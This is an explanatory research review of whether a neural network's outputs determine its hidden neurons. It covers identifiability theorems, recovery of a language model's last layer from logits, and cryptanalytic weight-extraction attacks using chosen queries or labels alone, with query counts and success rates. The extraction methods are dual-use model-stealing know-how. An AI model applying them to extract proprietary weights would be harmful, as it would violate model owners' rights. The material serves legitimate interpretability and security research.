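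Further analysis of the logits can't determine the remaining rotation. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so normalisation works the same way on rotated vectors, and Carlini and colleagues prove that the other layers can be adjusted to compensate for the rotation. The only solution they suggest is to use knowledge of how the weights are stored. Providers often round weights to a small set of permitted values, and in principle only the true version of W may fit that set. Finding that version is NP-hard in general, though particular cases might be easier.

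Khilar confirmed the ellipsoid argument on an artificial model of width 64, where the recovered W matched the true one to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the rotation that best aligned them. Khilar could still recover the width when random noise was as large as the logits, but the error in W grew in proportion to the noise. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025) accurately recovered the ellipsoid of a trained model with 1 million parameters, also of width 64. They slightly underestimated its size because a small constant that prevents division by zero leaves the normalised vectors just inside the sphere.

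The time to fit the ellipsoid grows as the sixth power of the width, so increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 multiplies the time by about 69 billion. Finlayson and colleagues consider the fit infeasible for production models with known methods. For these models, the narrower ambiguity describes what the logits determine in principle, while the recoveries carried out in 2024 left an arbitrary invertible matrix undetermined.

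### Below the last layer

The rank argument depends on the final step being linear. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them.

Khilar argues that a better technique alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the outputs don't fully identify the internal units. In his second artificial model, a layer of 32 nonlinear neurons below the final layer reads a vector of 64 numbers, but the inputs occupy only 8 of its 64 dimensions. The weights for the other 56 dimensions, which make up 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the layer's 2,048 incoming weights (87.5%), can change without affecting any output. Adding two neurons whose contributions cancel would also leave the outputs unchanged, so the outputs don't determine the number of neurons.

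The 87.5% follows from the choice of 8 dimensions out of 64 and is not an estimate for a trained model. It also does not rule out recovering the layer's behaviour on the inputs it actually receives, and researchers have recovered earlier layers of small ReLU networks from chosen inputs. In the same model, the logits do carry some trace of the layer below. Their singular values indicated 40 dimensions, but within any small neighbourhood the hidden vectors varied in only 7 or 8. A curved surface can behave this way, just as a circle is one-dimensional but needs a plane to contain it. The gap between 40 and 8 shows that a nonlinear layer has bent a lower-dimensional set of inputs.

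### Low rank across sequences

Each list of logits so far has covered a single next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) considered longer continuations. Their table has a row for each opening text, or history, and a column for each pairing of a continuation, or future, with a token that could follow it. Each entry is that token's logit, minus the average logit, after the model has read the history followed by the future.

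The shape of W doesn't force this larger table to have low rank. The columns for one future have rank at most h, but each further future can add another h. With a width of 4,096 and 10,000 histories, three futures raise the limit to 12,288, which exceeds the number of rows and so doesn't restrict the rank.

Golowich and colleagues nevertheless found that low-rank tables approximate the real ones well in five trained models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 tokens per future. The singular values declined gradually, without the sharp fall that W produces. The i-th value shrank roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b. If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however big the table grows, but if α is below 1/2, the required rank grows with the table. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b had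 an α of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training. But 0.536 is only slightly above 1/2, and the claim about all possible texts extrapolates from tables that cover very few of them.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty report that the average error for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. They also prove that an algorithm with access to logits can efficiently learn a close copy of a model's output distribution, but their proof assumes that the error falls much faster than this.

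If the rank were exactly d for all histories and futures, a simple machine could produce the same outputs as the model. The machine would keep a list of d numbers and, for each token it reads, multiply the list by a matrix that depends on that token. It would then compute the next logits as weighted sums of the list. Those d numbers would summarise everything about the past that affects future outputs. They need not correspond to any neurons or features in the original network, which may compute the same outputs in a different way, and the outputs again determine the list only up to an invertible matrix.

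One of the experiments from October 2025 makes it still less likely that the structure belongs to particular units. Golowich and colleagues compared different models' linear relations between histories, such as one history's row being a weighted sum of other rows. The relations overlapped substantially, and they largely persisted when the researchers replaced the futures with randomly shuffled tokens. Relations shared by models with different internals can't be used to tell those internals apart. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether the list of d numbers contains recognisable concepts.

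## When does the input-output function determine the hidden units?

A language model's logits don't determine the coordinates of its last hidden layer, because the step from that layer to the logits is linear. Earlier layers are nonlinear, which can remove much of this ambiguity. If an observer knows a network's exact output for every possible input, the only things still undetermined are those that can differ between networks with the same outputs.

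### Differences that never reach the output

Besides the freedom to renumber and rescale neurons, some ReLU networks contain redundant neurons, which leave more undetermined.

| Inside the network | What the outputs leave open |
|---|---|
| A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero | Its incoming weights and bias |
| A neuron that never activates, such as ReLU(−a − b − 1) when a and b are never negative | Its outgoing weights, and much about its incoming ones |
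| Duplicate neurons | How they share their total weight: 3 ReLU(z) could be ReLU(z) + 2 ReLU(z) or 5 ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z) |
| A neuron with no incoming weights | How much of a constant comes from it and how much from the output's bias |
| Neurons that are active on every input | Their separate weights: for non-negative a and b, ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a + 2b) equals ReLU(2a) + ReLU(3b) |

Neurons that are always active respond linearly, so the input-output function depends only on their sum. They are common in deep networks because every layer after the first hidden layer receives only non-negative numbers.

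*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that networks with one hidden layer can have only one further source of ambiguity when their inputs can take any value. It comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and can affect even networks with no redundant neurons.

### Twin networks

Compare these two networks, each with three hidden neurons:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

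g(x1, x2) = 1 + ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

f and g return the same output for every input. This follows from applying the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) to each neuron of f. The linear parts add up to x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1, and what remains is g.

At the input (2, 1), the neurons of f take the values 2, 1 and 2, while all three neurons of g are 0. Both networks return 1, which in g comes only from the output bias.

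The twins also support different explanations of the same behaviour. Let x1 and x2 again record, as 1 or 0, whether each of two words occurs in a text. Both networks return 1 if at least one word occurs. The first counts the words and subtracts 1 when both are present, so it contains a detector for "both words". The second starts at 1 and subtracts 1 when neither is present, so it contains a detector for "neither word". Experiments on the outputs alone cannot determine which detector a network contains.

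Most networks have no twin of the same size. Reversing a neuron, so that it is active on the other side of its switching line, leaves a linear term whose slope is the neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. The output bias can offset the constant part of this term but not its slope, so the function stays the same only if the slopes from all the reversed neurons sum to zero. They do in the twins, where (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). Network A differs from f only in its second neuron's outgoing weight, which is 2. Its slopes are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and no nonempty subset of them sums to zero.

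Ramakrishnan turns this into a test for networks with one output. The function determines the network, up to renumbering and rescaling and among networks with the same number of neurons, if three conditions hold:

- no outgoing weight is zero;
- no two neurons switch along the same boundary;
- adding some of the slopes and subtracting others never gives zero.

Network A passes. So does almost every choice of weights, since failing requires an exact coincidence.

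Even so, network A is unique only if the observer knows that it has three neurons. A network with four neurons,

1 + ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2),

gives the same output everywhere. At (2, 1) its hidden values are 0, 1, 0 and 0, whereas network A's are 2, 1 and 2.

Uniqueness can also depend on differences too small to measure. If we change the first outgoing weight in both twins from 1 to 1.001, the slopes no longer cancel and the outputs differ by 0.001·x1. At (2, 1) the outputs differ by only 0.002, while the hidden values are still 2, 1 and 2 in one network and all zero in the other. An observer whose measurements are off by 0.01 couldn't tell the two networks apart at that input.

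The twins bend along the same lines and by the same amounts, so the geometry of the bends does not determine which side of a line a neuron is active on. Ramakrishnan uses a similar pair as a counterexample to a 2023 lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick. According to the lemma, a network is unique up to renumbering and rescaling if the intersections of its switching boundaries satisfy certain conditions, and his pair satisfies them. Methods that reconstruct a network from its bends therefore have to exclude such coincidences separately.

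### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

The classical theorems are about networks that use tanh instead of ReLU. Tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Unlike reversing a ReLU neuron, this leaves no linear term.

In 1992 Sussmann proved that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they can differ only in the order of their hidden neurons and in sign reversals. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. A network fails to be minimal only if some hidden neuron has no effect, some hidden neuron is constant, or two hidden neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.

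A minimal network with n neurons thus has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions, or 48 for three neurons. The observer can't tell which version produced the outputs, but they all have the same activations apart from order and sign. Tanh networks have no rescaling symmetry, so the outputs also determine the size of each activation.

Fefferman extended uniqueness to deep tanh networks in 1994. Under his conditions, the function determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the weights up to permutations and sign flips (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). The conditions exclude special cases, such as zero weights or two biases of equal magnitude in the same layer, but hold for almost every choice of weights.

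### Further symmetries in deep ReLU networks

Deep ReLU networks have symmetries that don't require any coincidence. A later layer can hide an earlier neuron's bend, as in this network with two hidden neurons in a row:

ReLU(ReLU(x + s) − 1 − s) = ReLU(x − 1) for every s above −1

The first neuron switches on at x = −s, but the second neuron outputs zero there, so the output doesn't bend at that point. At x = 2, the first neuron's activation is 2 if s is 0 and 7 if s is 5. Rescaling can't explain the difference, because the switching point also moves.

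*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows when this freedom disappears in a network with two hidden layers and at least two inputs. If some second-layer neuron is active anywhere on a first-layer neuron's switching boundary, then every network of the same shape that computes the same function has a neuron with that boundary. The theorem applies to generic networks, whose weights have no exact coincidences. The paper also constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking a network two layers at a time can't establish uniqueness.

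Even the number of layers can differ. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides are 0 for negative x, rise to 1 at x = 1 and stay there, but the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one.

They also describe all the ways in which two ReLU networks with one output can compute the same function on a bounded box of inputs. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1), the same function as network A's third neuron. Apart from some degenerate networks, two networks compute the same function if and only if the logic's axioms can turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. When the weights are real numbers, the axioms are extended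 to allow scaling. This characterises every symmetry but doesn't identify which of the equivalent networks was trained.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and every hidden layer of a deep ReLU network have width at least two, then for some open set of weight settings, the input-output function determines the weights up to renumbering and rescaling the hidden units. Random weights land in this set with positive probability, because an open set contains a small ball around each of its points. "Most" in the title refers to network shapes, not to weight settings.

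Each hidden neuron has one free scale, so the number of independent ways to change the function by changing the weights and biases is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. Network A with an output bias has thirteen weights and biases and three hidden neurons, so its function can change in ten independent ways.

Grillo and Montúfar also find open sets in which the weights are not identifiable even though no smaller network of the same depth computes the function. So minimality does not guarantee uniqueness in deep ReLU networks, as it does in Sussmann's theorem. Both kinds of open set can exist for the same network shape, so an observer can't determine from the shape alone whether a given trained network is identifiable.

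### More directions than dimensions

An observer may care less about exact weights than about which directions in the input affect the output. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that these can be found even when there are more of them than the input has dimensions. The unknown function has a single output and the form

f(x) = σ1(v1·x) + … + σn(vn·x),

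where each vi is a direction of length 1 in d dimensions and each response σi is an unknown function of one number. The responses can all differ, n may exceed d, and no sparsity is necessary. The assumptions are:

- Each response is 0 at 0, which only fixes where constants go.
- Each response is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than L times the change in its argument.
- The sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ.
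- The observer can query any input and gets an answer within ε of the true f.

The observer then chooses an accuracy ε′, a radius R and a failure probability δ. Liu proves that there is a number N, polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ), such that whenever ε is below 1/N, an algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sum of responses that stays within ε′ of f at every input of length up to R. The algorithm's running time and number of queries are polynomial in N.

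The algorithm can also return a list of directions, each within ε′ of some true vi or of −vi. The list covers every direction whose response differs from every straight line by at least ε′ somewhere between −R and R. It may miss some directions whose responses are nearly linear.

The twin networks are a small example. Both have the same three directions in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, so they are consistent with the theorem. But the response along (1, 0) is ReLU(x1) in one network and ReLU(−x1) in the other.

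If numbers c1, …, cn satisfy c1v1 + … + cnvn = 0, adding ci·t to each response σi(t) leaves f unchanged. The lists of numbers that satisfy this equation form the null space of the matrix whose columns are the directions vi. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the slopes of the responses are therefore undetermined in at least 9,000 independent ways. The outputs then determine where and how each response curves, but not its overall slope.

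A unit recovered here can also correspond to more than one neuron. ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 − 1) vary along the same direction, so they count as one response. A neuron and its reversal count as one too.

### Each response occupies one line

The proof uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector that points in the direction the wave varies and is longer when the wave varies faster. The response σi(vi·x) doesn't change when x moves perpendicular to vi, so the frequency vectors of its waves all lie on the line through the origin in the direction vi. The transform of f is therefore zero except on n such lines. A plane can contain any number of distinct lines through the origin, so the lines can be distinct even when there are more directions than dimensions.

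This method can't recover units with linear responses, because the Fourier transform of a linear function is zero everywhere except the origin, where all the lines cross. No other method could recover them from the input-output function alone, since x1 + x2 could be the sum of two linear responses along the axes or a single one, √2·t, along (1, 1)/√2.

A curved response isn't always enough either. For example,

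x1² + x2² = ((x1 + x2)/√2)² + ((x1 − x2)/√2)²,

so two squares along the axes equal two squares along the diagonals. Like a linear function, a polynomial has its whole transform at the origin. The Lipschitz assumption excludes squares and higher powers, whose slopes grow without limit, and leaves linear functions as the only exception.

To find the lines, Liu multiplies f by a bell-shaped weight of width ℓ. This makes the transform well defined but blurs each line into a tube about 1/ℓ wide. If ℓ is large enough, a response that is far enough from linear has detectable waves well outside the blur around the origin.

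The algorithm chooses random perpendicular axes and tries a fine grid of values for the first two frequency coordinates. The lines almost certainly remain separate in those two coordinates, so each grid point away from the origin is close to at most one line. The algorithm can then find the remaining coordinates one at a time without multiplying the number of candidates. At each step, it estimates how much of the transform lies near a candidate slice by averaging products of the outputs at pairs of inputs.

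### Chosen queries and passive samples

Recovering the units is computationally much harder for an observer who only receives randomly drawn inputs with their outputs. Liu cites lower bounds for this passive setting that grow exponentially with the smaller of n and d. Hardness results exist even for a single response of general shape, and for sums in which every response is a known function such as ReLU. The bounds are strong evidence that no efficient general method exists, but they apply only to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages.

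These results are about computing time, not identifiability. If random samples eventually cover the whole input space, they determine the same continuous function that queries would, and so the same directions. Liu's algorithm is fast because it uses pairs of inputs that differ only along chosen axes, and independent samples in many dimensions almost never contain such pairs.

The theorem covers only small errors in the answers, and the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the problem grows. Its statement doesn't give the exponents, so we can't calculate the permitted error or the number of queries for a particular model. The theorem also assumes that f is a sum of separate responses to the input, whereas a deep network applies further nonlinear steps to such sums.

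The most serious limitation for interpretability is that the observer must know the space in which features are directions and be able to query every point in it. A language model's concepts may correspond to directions in a middle layer, but an ordinary user supplies text, not arbitrary activations. The theorem could apply to someone who can set that layer's activations directly, if the rest of the network were close to a sum of responses. Sparse autoencoders, which also look for more directions than dimensions, need only recorded activations but lack the theorem's guarantee.

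### Several layers of powers

*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who knows a network's shape and gets exact answers to chosen queries can recover every weight in one class of deep networks. In this class, each hidden neuron raises its weighted sum to a fixed even power of at least 4. The networks have no biases, no layer is wider than the one before it, each hidden layer has at least two neurons, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. The weights must also avoid near-duplicate neurons and certain near-ties.

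The case k = 2 is excluded because sums of squares can have several decompositions, as x1² + x2² does. Liu's theorem doesn't apply to fourth powers because they are also polynomials, but sums of fourth powers can have a unique decomposition that a different method can find.

That method relies on a symmetry of the hidden layer. Let u be the list of first-layer weighted sums. Since k is even, changing the sign of any entry of u leaves the output unchanged. The algorithm draws inputs uniformly from the region where the output is at most 1, which is convex because the later weights are non-negative. For every sample, there is an equally likely one with the sign of u1 reversed, so the average of u1u2 is zero. By the same argument, the average product of any two different entries of u is zero, and so is the average product of the output's slopes with respect to those entries.

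The observer can't see u, but can compute two tables from queries. One contains the average products of the input coordinates, and the other the average products of the output's slopes along those coordinates. In the simplest case, with as many first-layer neurons as inputs, multiplying the second table by the first gives

W D W⁻¹,

where the columns of W are the neurons' incoming weights and D is zero off its diagonal. The special directions that this matrix only stretches, its eigenvectors, are the columns of W. They are unique if the diagonal entries of D all differ, which is one of the assumptions. The observer therefore gets the individual neurons, whereas the linear last layer of a language model revealed its hidden coordinates only up to an invertible matrix.

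Once the first layer is known, the observer can find inputs that produce a desired set of activations, and so query the second layer as if it were the first. The algorithm repeats this for each later hidden layer, using a variant of the method for the last one.

With probability at least 99%, it recovers all the weights to any chosen accuracy, except for the order of the neurons and the signs of the first-layer weights. Those signs don't affect the activations, because an even power removes them. The theorem also fixes each neuron's scale by convention.

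A network with three hidden layers and fourth-power activations computes a polynomial of degree 64. Fitting it as an arbitrary polynomial takes on the order of d⁶⁴ queries. Tang and colleagues reduce the exponent from 64 to 16 plus a term that the theorem doesn't specify. Their bound is still large. Ignoring constants and the required accuracy, the bound for the first layer alone grows as the 13th power of its width, which is 10¹³ for ten neurons. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound for the whole network by about 43. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need fewer queries in practice.

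Training a second network of the same shape to match the outputs would be simpler, but it can settle on the wrong weights. Tang and colleagues construct cases where this happens in networks with one hidden layer and fourth-power activations, because no small change to the wrong weights improves the fit.

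## How are hidden neurons recovered from chosen inputs, and at what scale?

A ReLU network's output is linear in pieces, and the boundaries between pieces are where some neuron switches on or off. Within one piece, each neuron is either active throughout or zero throughout, so the network reduces to a single linear function plus a constant. Rolnick and Körding search the outputs for these boundaries, then use each one to identify the neuron that caused it.

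### Recovering network A

Network A computes

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 2 ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Suppose an observer can query any input and knows that the network has one hidden layer, but doesn't know this formula. They might start by querying points along the line x2 = x1 − 2. As x1 goes from −1 to 3, the output's slope changes from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 1. Rolnick and Körding locate the bends by comparing the slopes over neighbouring intervals and subdividing wherever they differ. Here the bends are at (0, −2), (1.5, −0.5) and (2, 0).

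Next, the observer measures the gradient on both sides of each bend. The gradient is the pair of slopes in the x1 and x2 directions, and three nearby outputs are enough to calculate it.

| Bend | Gradient before | Gradient after | Jump | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | x1 = 0 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | x1 + x2 = 1 |
| (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | x2 = 0 |

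Each jump is a neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. The neuron's boundary is perpendicular to the jump and passes through the bend, which gives the bias. For example, the line through (1.5, −0.5) perpendicular to (−1, −1) is x1 + x2 = 1, so a neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) has a bias of −1. The slope along the search line falls at this bend, so the outgoing weight is negative. The slope rises at the other two bends, so their outgoing weights are positive.

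The scale of each neuron remains free, so the observer can set every outgoing weight to 1 or −1.

The observer also has to work out which side of its boundary each neuron is active on. ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1) have the same boundary and produce the same jump, so three neurons give eight combinations. One more measurement, the gradient at (−1, −1), identifies the right one. This gradient is (0, 0), and it must equal the sum of the contributions from the neurons active there. Each active neuron would contribute its jump with the sign reversed, so the jumps of the active neurons would have to sum to zero. No nonempty subset of (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1) does, so all three neurons are inactive at (−1, −1). The output there is 0, so the output bias is also 0, and the recovery is complete.

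This last step fails for the twin networks, whose jumps sum to zero. It also fails if the network has a direct linear path from input to output, because the first neuron could then be ReLU(−x1), with the direct path adding the missing x1.

### Why deeper boundaries bend

A first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more than two inputs, and extends across the whole input space. Boundaries from later layers bend. Let h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2) be the first two neurons of network A, and suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(h1 + 2h2 − 2). Its boundary is where h1 + 2h2 = 2. When x1 and x2 are both positive, this is the sloping line x1 + 2x2 = 2. When x1 is negative, h1 stays at 0 and the boundary becomes the horizontal line x2 = 1.

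The two lines meet at (0, 1), on the first neuron's boundary. There, the vector perpendicular to the second-layer boundary changes from (0, 2) to (1, 2). The difference, (1, 0), is the first neuron's incoming weights multiplied by the weight connecting the two neurons, which is 1. Once the observer has fixed the first neuron's scale, they can therefore calculate the connecting weight from the size of the bend.

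Rolnick and Körding prove that in almost every network that meets their conditions, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. If two boundaries cross and one bends, the bending one belongs to the neuron in the later layer. If neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. The algorithm fits a plane to the boundary near each boundary point it finds, then checks whether the boundary still follows that plane far away. If it does, the neuron is in the first layer.

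Once the observer knows the first layer, they can calculate its activations for any input and treat these as the inputs to a shallower network. They can repeat this for each later layer, but they still control only the original input. Neurons that output zero at a given input stay at zero when the input changes slightly, so the observer can't learn those neurons' outgoing weights from small changes. They have to combine measurements from inputs that activate different neurons.

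Errors also build up from layer to layer. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the sine of the angle between a neuron's recovered and true incoming weights is at most 2ε/δ. ε is the total error in the measurements after the observer has passed them through the recovered earlier layers, and δ is small when the measurements hardly vary in some direction that matters. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and δ is 10⁻³, the sine can be as large as 0.002. That error then adds to ε for the next layer.

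In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, including networks trained on MNIST, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The later layers had only 10 neurons, except when they varied the second layer's width. They sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights because some pairs of boundaries never cross. The number of queries needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its width.

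### Training several imitators

The boundary method needs sharp bends, which networks with smooth activation functions don't have. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) instead trains new networks to imitate the original's outputs and looks for neurons that recur across them.

For a network with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 imitators of the same size reached zero error. Imitators with at least twice as many hidden neurons led to an exact reconstruction of the original network.

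A larger imitator that matches the original perfectly must contain every neuron of the original. It may also contain duplicates, as well as surplus neurons that cancel one another or add only a constant or linear term. The original neurons' incoming weights recur across training runs, while those of surplus neurons vary. Martinelli and colleagues therefore group similar incoming weights across all the imitators, keep the groups that recur often enough, and merge each group into one neuron. With ReLU, the signs of a recovered neuron's incoming weights may be reversed, so they add a linear correction. They then train the resulting network further to reduce the remaining error.

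The method correctly identified 118 of 150 small artificial networks designed to be difficult, using imitators four times as wide as the original. It also recovered a 256-neuron layer from a network trained on MNIST, with about 1% too many neurons. ReLU networks were harder, and the method returned 12% too many neurons for a 64-neuron ReLU layer trained on MNIST and 92% too many for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The deepest MNIST network had three hidden layers of 30 neurons, and the reconstruction had four extra neurons in the last of them.

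In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) doubled the width to 512 neurons and found that the method worked with some choices of inputs and failed with others. They scored each neuron by the cosine distance between its recovered and true incoming weights, which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

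| Inputs to the 512-neuron network | Number | Average distance | Worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With randomly rotated images added | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| With brightened and darkened images added | 180,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

Recovery failed even though the 60,000 images, with ten logits each, gave 600,000 equations for the network's 407,050 unknown weights and biases. The imitators matched the logits closely on the MNIST images but were far off on pictures of clothing, so a close fit to the queries was not evidence that their neurons were correct.

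In the successful set, the researchers added a random positive amount to every pixel of one copy of each image and subtracted a random amount from every pixel of another. Noise centred on zero didn't work. Beiser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each neuron's weighted sum varies. Over 784 pixels, noise centred on zero largely cancels out, whereas noise in one direction can push the sum past the curved part of the activation function. This resembles crossing a boundary in a ReLU network. However, they chose their activation function for its lack of symmetry, so the result doesn't show that 512 ReLU neurons are equally easy to recover.

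### Getting past the third layer

Cryptography researchers have taken the boundary method further. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Haolin Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered an MNIST network with 100,000 parameters in 2020, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour. They first found each neuron's incoming weights up to an overall sign. They then searched for the signs, which took time exponential in the number of neurons.

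In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to determine the signs. They reported that it worked on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters. As Liu and colleagues point out, the experiment assumed that the observer already had all the weights except the signs. No method at the time could supply those weights for such a deep network, because recovery stalled at about the third layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) still describes the experiment as extracting the network.

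Liu and colleagues found two causes. First, the measurements often gave too few independent equations, and the method then returned wrong weights. Second, a deeper neuron could be mistaken for one in the layer under study. If the same neurons between that layer and the deeper neuron are active at every measured point, the deeper neuron's boundary looks flat in the layer's coordinates, as the boundary of a neuron in that layer would.

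After correcting for both, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The recovered network's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. The observer saw the network's raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and knew the number and width of the layers in advance.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the observer can also find the number of layers and their widths. The observer guesses a layer's width and continues to the next layer. If the guess is too large, the next layer's recovered weights end in one zero for each extra neuron, so a guess of 5 for a true width of 3 produces two zeros.

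### When the observer sees only labels

Many classifiers return only the most likely class. An observer who sees only this label can't measure the slope of the scores, but can trace the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal. This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a hidden neuron switches on or off. Enough bends caused by the same neuron determine its incoming weights up to scale and sign.

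*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presents a more efficient way to determine the sign. A neuron's incoming weights affect the direction of the decision boundary only on the neuron's active side, so the alignment between the weights and that direction varies more there than on the silent side. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested, compared with 337 for the previous method. However, the researchers supplied exact bends and exact weights for the earlier layers in this comparison, which labels alone would not have provided.

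They then ran the whole procedure from labels alone on four smaller networks, each with 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
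| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were active on at most 1% of Gaussian noise inputs, if at all. The agreement figures also come from Gaussian noise inputs, 100,000 per network, so they don't show how often the copies agree on real images. A neuron that noise almost never activates could still respond to a real image.

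These are strong results for access to labels alone. An earlier demonstration with the same access used an artificial network with perpendicular weights, which made the signs much easier to find, whereas Ito and colleagues used trained networks. But the attack needs many queries. The networks have about 14,000 weights and biases each, and even the runs that used fewer queries needed roughly 390,000 per parameter. Labels also don't determine the logits, since doubling every logit, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which is highest.

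Agreement on labels is weak evidence that the neurons were recovered correctly. Biswas and colleagues also aim to recover neurons from labels, but they disclose that several steps of their experiments use gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. When they stopped using the true weights to determine the signs, the signs became less accurate, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals. Agreement ranged from 98.90% to 99.92% over 40 runs on their two smallest artificial networks, but was only 56.40% and 58.29% on two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

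Biswas and colleagues also compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they found between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, though the advantage didn't hold for every network and layer. One likely reason is that a leaky neuron always passes on some of any change in its input, so the weights leaving it stay visible. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports complete recovery for PReLU, a similar function whose constant is learned during training. The observer in that work saw either the raw outputs, all the class probabilities, or only the highest few probabilities.

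### How far this is from a language model

LLaMA 7B is a small language model by current standards, but it has about 17,000 times as many parameters as the 512-neuron network.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Beiser and colleagues, from logits | 512 in one layer | 407,050 |
| Liu and colleagues, from raw outputs (CIFAR-10) | 8 layers of 8 | 25,097 |
| Ito and colleagues, from labels | 6 layers of 16 | 14,090 |
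| LLaMA 7B | not recovered | about 7 billion |

Some of the obstacles are mathematical, so more queries or better arithmetic won't remove them. If two connected neurons are never active together, the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no method can recover it from outputs. Ito and colleagues describe other weights that only seem unrecoverable. In these cases, the earlier neuron is always inactive on the later neuron's boundary, so that boundary doesn't reveal the weight. But the two neurons are active together elsewhere, and the weight affects boundaries in the following layer, which they used to recover it.

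Language models present further difficulties. Many use smooth activation functions, which have no bends to find. All the recoveries above also relied on inputs that can take any numerical value, whereas an ordinary user of a language model can only supply text. The cryptanalytic study of GLU blocks recovers a kind of layer that is common in language models, but only as an isolated block. Inside a working model, a user can't set such a layer's inputs or read its outputs. The same study notes that earlier work on complete transformers has targeted the output layer instead.

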